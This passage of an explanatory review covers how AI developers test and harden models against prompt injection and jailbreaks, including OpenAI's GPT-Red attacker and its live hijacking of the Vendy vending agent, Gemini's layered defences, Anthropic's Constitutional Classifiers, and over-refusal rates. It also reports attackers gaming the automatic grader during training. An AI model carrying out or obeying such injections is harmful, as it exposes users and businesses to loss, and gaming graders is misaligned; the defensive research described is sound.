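The left side is the average result for the list, and the right side is the result for the best attack anyone could devise. A real attacker cares about the right side. Retraining on old attacks and their close relatives can greatly lower the left side while barely changing the right. An adaptive test is an attempt to estimate the right side by searching for the best attack, much like the inner part of Mądry and colleagues' formula.

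Testing on a list of old attacks also exaggerates the improvement by inflating the attack success rate before the patch, since attacks are usually listed because they worked on an earlier system.

Google DeepMind tested defences proposed by other researchers, along with some of its own. Several worked well against basic attacks but much worse once attackers could adapt to them. One of these defences marks off untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions, and another has the model check its own work for signs of manipulation. Nasr and colleagues (2025) later found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated most of a range of published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

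Fixed tests are still useful because they are easy to run and repeat, and they can reveal when an update has reopened an old flaw. But developers shouldn't cite the results as a measure of security.

### More capable models are not safer by default

Shi and colleagues found that greater capability does not by itself make a model more secure against prompt injection, even though a more capable model might be better at recognising obvious tricks. This is probably partly because developers train models to follow instructions, and a model that is better at following the user's instructions may also be better at following an attacker's.

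This fits with Liu and colleagues' finding, on much smaller models, that the larger Qwen models gained more from safety training. Capability may help a model learn a defence, but developers still have to train the model to use it. They therefore can't assume a new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is a good reason to run the attackers against every version.

### Defences outside the model

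Google DeepMind wrote that no model is "completely immune", even after hardening, and that its goal was to make attacks harder and more expensive. Google therefore adds other defences around Gemini, and *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, which it published in June 2025, lists five. Classifiers check emails and files for malicious instructions. Google also adds reminders around the content for the model to stick to the user's task. Another layer removes suspicious links and blocks outside images, which could otherwise carry data out. The assistant asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, and notifies users when Google has blocked an attack.

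As a hypothetical example of what another layer can add, suppose an injection fools the model 30% of the time and a classifier misses 20% of injections. If the two fail independently, only 6% of attacks get past both. But an adaptive attacker will look for wording that defeats the model and the classifier together. If the classifier misses 60% of the injections that fool the model, 18% of attacks succeed.

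Layers of defense are therefore most valuable when they fail for different reasons. A rule that the assistant may not send an email without the user's approval works however persuasive the injected text is to a language model, but only if the user reads the request before clicking "yes". People who see too many requests stop reading them. Confirmation also takes every user some time, including the great majority who are not under attack.

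### What Google has reported since

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the loop worked by April 2026 for Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software. New attacks come from Google's human testers, its automated attackers, outside researchers whom Google pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, classify it and assign it to someone. A system called Simula then generates variants of the attack, as Peng and colleagues did in Rapid Response. Google uses the variants to retrain its classifiers, rewrite the instructions it gives to other defensive models, and harden Gemini.

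Retraining takes time, so Google also has defences that engineers can change by updating a configuration. These include the confirmation requests, link cleaning, and rules about which tools the assistant may use in sequence. For an urgent threat, engineers can block text matching a particular pattern. Such a filter is easy to evade, but it seems reasonable as a stopgap until a more general fix is ready.

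Google measures a repair by simulating attacks on its applications with the new defence on and then off. This comparison is better controlled than the one between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, because only the defence changes. Google also keeps some of the generated attacks out of training, but these are variants from the same catalogue, so a defence could do well on them and much worse on a new kind of attack, as CHASE showed.

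Gavish writes that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient in routine use, but he doesn't give figures for either claim or say how often the classifiers block harmless emails. The catalogue of attacks is internal, which keeps it away from attackers but also prevents other companies from using it to check their own assistants.

Google also gave few numbers for Gemini 3. In the model card, the document that accompanies a release, it claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections", but VentureBeat pointed out that the card compared the model with earlier versions and gave no absolute attack success rates. A relative improvement is hard to use without those rates. If an assistant's attack success rate is halved, the result is fairly good if the rate started at 1%, but few people should trust the assistant with their email if it started at 60%.

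Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. According to *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, a guide from Future AGI, which sells protective filters, Google reported an attack success rate of 0.7% for Argon across 15 adaptive attempts on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Google also said that Argon had the best result on that benchmark.

The meaning of 0.7% depends on how Gray Swan counts. If attackers broke 0.7% of the scenarios within 15 attempts, a single attempt worked about 0.05% of the time. If 0.7% of individual attempts worked, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would have about a 10% chance of at least one success. Either rate would be far lower than the 2025 paper suggests for Gemini 2.0, but the two tests use different scenarios and attackers, so the size of the gap isn't meaningful. A low rate also doesn't make a model immune.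 In a public contest that Gray Swan ran, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026).

Argon also has new safeguards against misuse by its own users. Smaller models screen requests using the whole conversation as context, probes read Argon's internal activity, and a monitor can stop the model mid-task. Future AGI describes these safeguards as tied to cyber and biological misuse, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers how well they resist jailbreaks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Good results in those areas would not show that Argon can ignore a planted instruction to forward someone's passport number, because such an instruction contains nothing about weapons or hacking.

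The 2025 success rates therefore no longer describe Google's best model, but the method behind them is recognisably the one Gavish described a year later. Not all of Google's systems run on its best model, either. Future AGI notes that Argon's extra protection against injections covers only requests sent to Argon, and that cheaper models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash have their own safety behaviour. A business that moves its email assistant from Argon to Flash to save money would have to test it again.

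## OpenAI's GPT-Red: an attacker trained to harden GPT-5.6

OpenAI uses the same basic loop as Google to protect its models from prompt injection, but has put unusual resources into the attacker. In July 2026 it announced GPT-Red, a model trained to find prompt injections that work on other models. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, nobody has documented a larger safety training run.

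GPT-Red mostly writes indirect injections, like those in Google's test emails, and direct injections, which the user types. In a direct injection, a customer might try to trick a shop's chatbot into revealing a discount code that the shop told it to keep secret. The chatbot should obey the shop, because OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's, and last any text from outside sources.

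### How the training works

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train at the same time. Liu and colleagues had used this approach in much smaller experiments. Each round starts with a task that OpenAI already uses to train its models, such as researching a question on the web or fixing a program. The attacker gets a goal, such as obtaining simulated private data, and one place to insert its attack where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, such as the body of an email. It sends an attack, sees how the defender responds, revises the attack and eventually submits a final version. The defender then carries out the task with that version in place.

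The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the original task. These rewards are usually not exact opposites, because if the defender ignores the planted instruction but also abandons the user's task, neither model earns a reward. This setup therefore doesn't reward the attacker for provoking gibberish or the defender for refusing to open the email.

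Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules of the scenario, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it. A real attacker might control one comment on a web page, but not the search engine that found the page. If GPT-Red could win by changing things that no outsider can change, it would have little reason to look for realistic attacks, and defenders would learn to resist attacks that never happen. In jailbreak scenarios, the researchers also reject any attack that already contains the harmful material and only asks the model to translate or reword it, because the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

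Some false wins got past these checks. The attackers often exploited unclear wording in the defender's instructions, so the automatic grader counted a reasonable answer as a violation. Training then rewards the attacker for fooling the grader and penalises the defender for behaving well, a problem similar to the faulty reward model in ARES. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released with the model, describes a later version of the company's direct-injection tests with clearer grading that is harder to exploit.

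An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many models at once, including some that were good at resisting different kinds of attack. Because no single trick works on all of them, the attacker does better by probing each one for its own weaknesses. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was adjusting to each defender.

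In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning improved faster, and ended up more resistant to direct injections, than defenders trained against a fixed one. Paulus and colleagues also found that a learning attacker worked better, although in their experiment a fixed attacker gave most of the benefit. Later versions of OpenAI's attacker were better at breaking earlier defenders, so the attacker did not seem to lose old skills as it learned new ones.

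GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in the self-play that trained GPT-Red. After that training ended, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate injections and mixed them into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, along with a wide range of ordinary tasks. Because GPT-Red was no longer learning from its failures, GPT-5.6 could become very good at resisting it without becoming equally good at resisting other attackers. To address this, OpenAI keeps training stronger attackers. It had already used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red on earlier models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper *GPT-Red* and with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's summary of it.

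### What GPT-Red could break

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Gray Swan, several AI developers and two government institutes, is based on a public contest in which people wrote attacks for a set of scenarios. To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from the contest, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. None of these scenarios or goals had appeared in GPT-Red's training.

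The gap between GPT-Red's 84% and the human attackers' 13% partly reflects unequal numbers of attempts, not only skill at writing attacks. GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.1 before submitting attacks, and it did better the more it practised. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5, the model it built GPT-Red from. Without practice, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers. With practice, it did much better, though not as well as GPT-Red. So some of GPT-Red's advantage over people comes from repeated practice, which any capable model can do, and the rest comes from its training.

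The researchers also caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. The contest scenarios can't test for this because they specify the attacker's goal and where the attack goes.

A test on a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs for its user, shows more clearly what the training added. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 had the same chance to practise, and both tried to get the agent to leak data in ten scenarios kept out of training. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to break harder ones. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only ten scenarios and three runs each.

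OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working business, if a small one. Vendy is an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It takes requests from customers, sets prices and orders stock. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on, and three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents
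- cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red achieved all three against the live agent. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the result.

This is one agent, and few outside attackers would have a simulation that closely matches their target. But the result does show that attacks developed in simulation can work on a real system even when GPT-Red has only partial information about it. It also shows how much depends on the software around the model. Vendy already had a minimum price, but it was fifty cents, too low to protect an item worth $100. A minimum based on each item's cost would have limited the damage even after the attack had worked on the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends that ordinary program code check every action against the permissions of the person asking. This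 check would prevent one customer from canceling another's order, however persuasive the message.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI has published several results for GPT-5.6, and they are easy to confuse because some count successful attacks and others count attacks resisted.

| Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | Attempts that succeed | about 0.05% (Sol) |
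| Indirect injections by GPT-Red, in scenarios like the contest's | Attempts that succeed | 3.77% (Sol), 3.32% (Terra), 2.94% (Luna) |
| One newly found class of direct injection | Attacks resisted | 5.2% for GPT-5.1, 95.9% for GPT-5.6 |
| Hardest attacks and tasks kept out of training | Attacks resisted | from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Human attacks from the contest | Attacks resisted | 100%, after correcting one grading error |

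OpenAI features the 0.05% figure most prominently, but it is the least informative about other attackers. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the test mainly shows that the training worked against GPT-Red. The test also covers only direct injections. Indirect injections succeeded about 75 times as often, although the scenarios differ too much for an exact comparison. The indirect rate matters more for anyone whose assistant reads email or browses the web.

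The 3.77% success rate for indirect injections is low per attempt, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, about 44% of attackers would succeed at least once in 15 tries. The true figure could be lower if a few weak scenarios produced most of the successes, or higher if attackers learn from each failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Gray Swan later tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own collection of indirect injections and estimated a 27.0% success rate within 15 attempts. Gray Swan used different attacks and scenarios, but both estimates suggest that a persistent attacker would often have succeeded.

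OpenAI's indirect test leaves out the other defences that surround the model in a real product, so its rates overstate what an attacker would achieve there. TechRepublic also points out that the rates are not the probability of a real breach.

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% was measured on a class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. The researchers built the test from the attacks of an attacker that specialised in that class. The test therefore targeted one of GPT-5.1's worst weaknesses, and its score of 5.2% is a poor measure of how it handled injections in general. The improvement is still impressive because the flaw was real and GPT-5.1 had already gone through substantial training to resist injections. Another research group independently discovered the same class at about the same time, so OpenAI could not have relied on keeping it secret.

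The best evidence about new attacks comes from the attacks and tasks kept out of training. In one test, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of a set of strong GPT-Red attacks and tested it on the more successful half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and left coding agents out of this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on every set and 89% on the best, so almost half may still have worked on the worst set. An ordinary attacker would do worse, because the researchers picked these attacks for their strength and some apparent failures are grading mistakes. But GPT-5.6 still resists unfamiliar attacks much less than GPT-Red's usual ones, the same problem that CHASE had on a smaller scale.

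GPT-5.6's perfect score on the contest's human attacks is weaker evidence, because it comes from a fixed list of old attacks.

As with Gemini 2.5, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from training on the attacks. On an older fixed set of injections in search results and other outside content, resistance rose from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 57% for GPT-5.2, 70% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That timing fits OpenAI's account of increasingly strong attackers, but OpenAI has not published a comparison between GPT-5.6 and the same model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The small self-play experiment was better controlled, but it used a smaller model and only direct injections.

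### Whether GPT-5.6 became less useful

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 refused more or had become less capable, and reported that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". The company takes this as a sign that GPT-5.6 is better at resisting malicious instructions and isn't just refusing legitimate requests or misusing its tools.

OpenAI's summary of *GPT-Red* gives no figures to support this claim. The paper lists over-refusal among the things the researchers measured, but reports no over-refusal rate in its main text or appendix. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many harmless requests OpenAI tried, how difficult they were, or how large a change would have counted as an effect.

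The claim is still plausible, because defenders earn their reward by finishing the user's task, so refusing goes unrewarded during training. Some indirect evidence also suggests that GPT-5.6 did not become more cautious overall. In a later OpenAI test of harmless biology questions, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1%, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But those questions contain no instructions from third parties, so the test doesn't measure whether the model has become too cautious about documents.

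That suspicion is the most likely side effect, as it is for Gemini. Coding agents routinely follow instructions in files. OpenAI's scenarios do not let the attacker change the files where users leave standing instructions, so the training gives GPT-5.6 no reason to distrust those. It should also learn to ignore commands in a random web page. The difficult cases lie between these two, such as the installation guide for a program the user has asked the agent to install, which a stranger wrote but the agent has to follow.

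GPT-5.6's new safeguards against cyber misuse block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that they also get in the way of harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a fallback model. A security engineer who found GPT-5.6 more restrictive than GPT-5.5 was probably running into these safeguards, not the effects of GPT-Red.

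### Jailbreaks and other gaps

GPT-Red's training focused on text injections. The researchers say it included smaller amounts of jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations, and that they plan to add more of these. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes GPT-Red as weak at attacks over several exchanges and limited with image-based injection.

In September, OpenAI tested several models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that GPT-Red and other attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. It ran the tests without the classifiers that protect the models in normal use.

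| Jailbreak prompts resisted | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The low scores for the two older models partly reflect how OpenAI chose the prompts and do not describe normal use, though comparing those two models is still informative. GPT-5.6 Sol was far better than its predecessors at resisting injections, but it was about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-5.5, and somewhat easier on high-risk biology. OpenAI had found much the same in July with attackers that adapt over several turns. Learning to ignore an instruction in an email evidently does little to help a model recognise a harmful request from its own user.

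This makes sense because the two skills have little in common. To resist an injection, a model must identify who wrote an instruction, because even a harmless-looking instruction from the wrong person is an attack. A jailbreak comes from the model's legitimate user, so the model must instead detect that the answer would be harmful. OpenAI relied heavily on classifiers around GPT-5.6 to defend against jailbreaks. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and committed to continuing these searches after release.

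### Why OpenAI keeps the attacker to itself

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it offers to the public, so that attackers can't use the malicious skills GPT-Red learned in training. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI has no plans to release GPT-Red, and quotes Dylan Hunn, one of the model's creators, as saying that it is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work". The abilities GPT-Red showed in the Vendy test would also work on other companies' agents, including ones with access to more valuable things.

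Keeping the attacker and defender separate also addresses Paulus and colleagues' objection to using one model for both roles, because the public model gets only the defensive training.

Because of this decision, other developers can't run GPT-Red against their own models, and outside researchers can't check its success rates or look for kinds of attack that it misses. OpenAI published a sample of GPT-Red's attacks in the paper, though, mostly next to examples of GPT-5.6 ignoring them. Both developers and attackers can learn from these, and other companies' models may not have had the same training as GPT-5.6.

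Withholding GPT-Red also gives only partial protection, since GPT-5.5 was already a fairly good attacker when it could practise. It is still sensible, because it denies attackers a finished product and gives defenders time. The case for withholding GPT-Red would be stronger if OpenAI also offered to test other companies' systems, as it did with Vendy.

### What changed with GPT-6

OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. Resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so successful attempts became about 18 times rarer. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%, so that test can measure almost no further progress.

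Gray Swan's test showed a smaller improvement. On 1,810 attacks from its contests, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about three. Counting 15 attempts instead of one explains part of why the improvement was smaller, but if the attempts are independent, the single-attempt rate also fell by a factor of only about 3.5. The most likely explanation is that Astra trained against attackers like GPT-Red and not against Gray Swan's contestants. The 0.7% that Google reported for Gemini 4 Argon also comes from a Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts, but the two companies may have used different sets of attacks, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the models.

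Astra's resistance to jailbreaks improved even more, as the table above shows. An attacker whose prompts OpenAI never used in training wrote half of the prompts in each category, which makes it less likely that Astra had just memorised familiar attacks. Astra also did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that adapt over several turns.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. In biology, though, it refused more of them. Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of the harmless biology questions in OpenAI's own test, twice the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. The outside group SecureBio tested both models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%, but it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%. OpenAI's claim may still be true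 across all subjects, but Astra seems slightly less convenient for biologists. The likely cause is stronger protection against misuse, since these tests contain no planted instructions.

GPT-6 Luna, one of the smaller GPT-6 models, also resisted far more jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that some of its higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

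At the end of September, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run on Astra and work continuously across a user's email, messages and other accounts. A dot may read thousands of messages from strangers without the user watching, so it is an obvious target for injections. OpenAI ran 100 simulations, and in each one a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks by a version of GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red refined a single email over many attempts, and all 2,638 valid attempts failed.

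If every email were an independent trial, the first result would imply a true success rate below about 0.02%. But the emails within a simulation shared the same dot and setting, so they were not independent. With 100 simulations, OpenAI could have seen no successful attacks even if the true rate were as high as about 3% per simulation. The dots often flagged suspicious emails and asked the user what to do. OpenAI does not report how often they did this with harmless emails, so it is unclear how much the user still has to supervise.

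Human testers found problems that GPT-Red had not. They posed as colleagues or online services and exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when dots asked for permission. Most of the attacks took considerable preparation, and they often depended on the user having given the dot very broad instructions. OpenAI rewrote the rules on when a dot must ask its user before acting, which fixed these problems in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask.

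## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: filters trained on generated examples

OpenAI relied heavily on filters to protect GPT-5.6 from jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also relies on filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, and has published the design and test results of two generations of them. They are mainly meant to stop people from using universal jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

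Anthropic's researchers first tried training the model on successful attacks. In early experiments, the resistance it gained did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. They then turned to separate filters, which they could retrain without changing the model.

### From a written list to a filter

The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that introduced the method, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

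*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the list used for chemical weapons. The forbidden side covers acquiring, making and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed side is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and fireworks. It also includes some clearly harmful topics, such as making a fake ID, because this filter is meant to block only help with chemical weapons. The main model's own training is supposed to deal with everything else.

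Next, the researchers turned the list into examples using a "helpful-only" language model, which Anthropic had trained to help but not to refuse. It wrote requests covering every category and answered them, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless requests and answers from contractors.

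For the first version, Anthropic also had a model write new attacks based on descriptions of known ones. It dropped this step from the next version because the supposedly harmless examples that resulted were too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data less reliable.

This method requires a model to write the text that the filter should block, so publishing the training data would be dangerous. Sharma and colleagues also left some details of the method out of the paper for security reasons.

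Finally, the researchers trained two classifiers, each of which started as a Claude model. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token $w_t$, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off as soon as

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t) > \tau$$

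where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Users can therefore start reading an answer before it is complete. The drawback is that some harmful text may already be on the screen when the cut comes. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, this happened 1.17% of the time, according to an AI judge.

### Changing the list changes the filter

To cover a new threat, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, without having to wait for real attacks and label them by hand. Sharma and colleagues did this when they replaced their first list, which covered all four kinds of weapon, with the one for chemical weapons. In August 2026, Anthropic used the same procedure to let more harmless requests through, rewriting the biology list for its Claude Fable 5 model.

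Including examples from the allowed side of the list in training made the classifiers over 40% more robust against attacks. Harmless examples help catch harmful requests because of how the researchers set the thresholds. They looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations. SecWest's false-positive budget is the same idea. A classifier that misclassifies chemistry homework as weapons production needs a high threshold to stay within the budget, so it misses more attacks.

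The list also gives developers a fairly simple way to fix over-refusal. If the filter keeps blocking a harmless subject, they can add that subject to the allowed side and retrain. Sharma and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this reduced false positives.

### The prototype and the updated system

The 2025 results come from two different systems, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

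| | Prototype | Updated system |
|---|---|---|
| What it blocks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons only |
| Who attacked it | 183 active testers, for over 3,000 hours | A program, with 10,000 generated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |
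| Extra computing cost | High | 23.7% |

To test the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. An AI grader compared the answers with those of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in even half as much detail. The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious, since the researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours.

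One report seemed to succeed at first because a bug in the software around the classifier released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. It would not have mattered to someone collecting the answers that the classifier itself had worked.

Nobody could have sold a service that refused 44% of its traffic, so this test mostly showed that a very strict filter can withstand skilled attackers. To reduce refusals, the researchers expanded the allowed list, generated more training data and adjusted the thresholds. They also cut costs by using a smaller Claude model for the classifiers.

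They then tested the updated system on generated attacks, many using techniques they had kept out of the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

Some of the fall in refusals from 44% to 0.38 percentage points came from narrowing what the classifiers covered. When the researchers applied the same improved methods to a list covering all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. That is far below the prototype's rate, but more than four times the figure Anthropic featured.

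The paper also compares the filter's effect with that of the model's own training. On a sample of the prompts that people had used against the prototype, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the classifier that reads requests lowered it to 2%, and adding the one that reads answers lowered it to 0.5%. The model's training clearly prevented few of the harmful answers in this sample, though the prompts are not typical jailbreaks because the testers were trying to beat a guarded system.

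### How much partial jailbreaks matter

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected to the goal of the prototype test. He argued that a jailbreak answering only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection. Several testers found such partial jailbreaks, and nine reports gave substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, by the half-detail standard.

Sharma and colleagues' reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best tester got full detail on six of the ten questions, so an attacker facing the filter would complete each step with probability

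$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Without the filter, the probability is 0.95, so over $N$ steps the filter makes success less likely by a factor of $(0.95/0.77)^N$. For 50 steps, this factor is about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues simulated the model and got around 100,000.

For five steps, however, the factor is less than three. The argument is persuasive only for long projects, so Willison's objection holds wherever a few good answers would be enough. The model also assumes that the steps are independent and that a novice can't recover from a bad answer by asking again. The researchers offer it only as an illustration.

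### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers that filtered content about chemical weapons. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions, and an automatic grader showed them whether each answer contained enough detail to count.

No participant got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another jailbreak was a borderline case because it needed substantial changes for some questions. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total. It asked participants to follow its disclosure policy, and it described the successful attacks only in general terms when it announced the results.

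Anthropic's figures of 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort include only people who passed at least one question. Almost 14,000 people tried the challenge altogether.

The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. A real attacker has no grader and would have to try an answer to find out whether it was right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have investigated users who kept setting them off. But a real attacker may have more than a week, and a better reason to keep trying than a prize of $10,000 or $20,000.

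According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025), which covers the first classifiers the company planned to use in its products, each of the four took at least 33 hours, and the average was about 50. That is a serious obstacle for a casual troublemaker, but little more than a working week for someone skilled and strongly motivated. Once the discoverer of a universal jailbreak posted it online, anyone could use it in minutes.

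The winning jailbreaks also tended to produce less detailed answers than an unguarded model did on seven of the eight questions. This is partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they might have gotten more detail if they had kept trying.

### Retraining after a discovery

The same document describes how Anthropic would patch the filter after a new jailbreak, using the Rapid Response method of retraining on generated variants. To test this, the researchers took about 16,000 prompts from the human testing of the prototype and split them by date. They trained on variants of the earlier attacks and tested on the later ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

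Splitting the prompts by date is a better test than Peng and colleagues could run, because the later attacks came from people who were still inventing new ones. But the later prompts came from the same testing programme as the earlier ones, and probably often from the same people. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one or two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days.

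The patch also made the filter block more harmless questions, raising its false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably undo this by generating more harmless examples of advanced biology. Without that correction, a few rounds of quick patching could make the filtered model useless to biologists while barely changing the overall refusal rate.

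Anthropic expected the filter to have some holes despite patching, with effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks available on at most one day in every five to ten. To find these jailbreaks quickly, it planned to pay outsiders for reports, monitor forums and black markets, and check past conversations with slower, more powerful classifiers. It also planned to exempt some vetted customers from the filter.

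### The 2026 redesign

Further testing showed that attackers could evade the first-generation system, which checked the request and the answer separately, by making each look harmless by itself. More training examples could not fully fix this, because the classifier that checked the answer did not process the request.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The new classifier cut the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities by about half but needed 50% more computing power than the old pair.

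To reduce the computing power needed, the developers added a first classifier that uses less of it. This classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a second, more computationally demanding classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computing power but does not block the user, so the first stage can be oversensitive. A harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the developers had to set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

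They then replaced the first stage with a probe, which needs even less computation. The main model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it writes. A probe multiplies these by weights learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example Cunningham and colleagues give using open models from Google, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

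A single odd token could give a harmless answer a high score, so in training the researchers averaged the score over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} \left( W^\top a_{t-k} + b \right)$$

Here $a_{t-k}$ denotes the activations at a given token, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned parameters. Another difficulty was that the training labels covered whole exchanges, and a harmful answer can begin with several harmless sentences. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe is not penalized for a low score on a harmless opening, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm, which in use would end the answer.

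In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the separate classifier. The combination did better than either alone because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers do.

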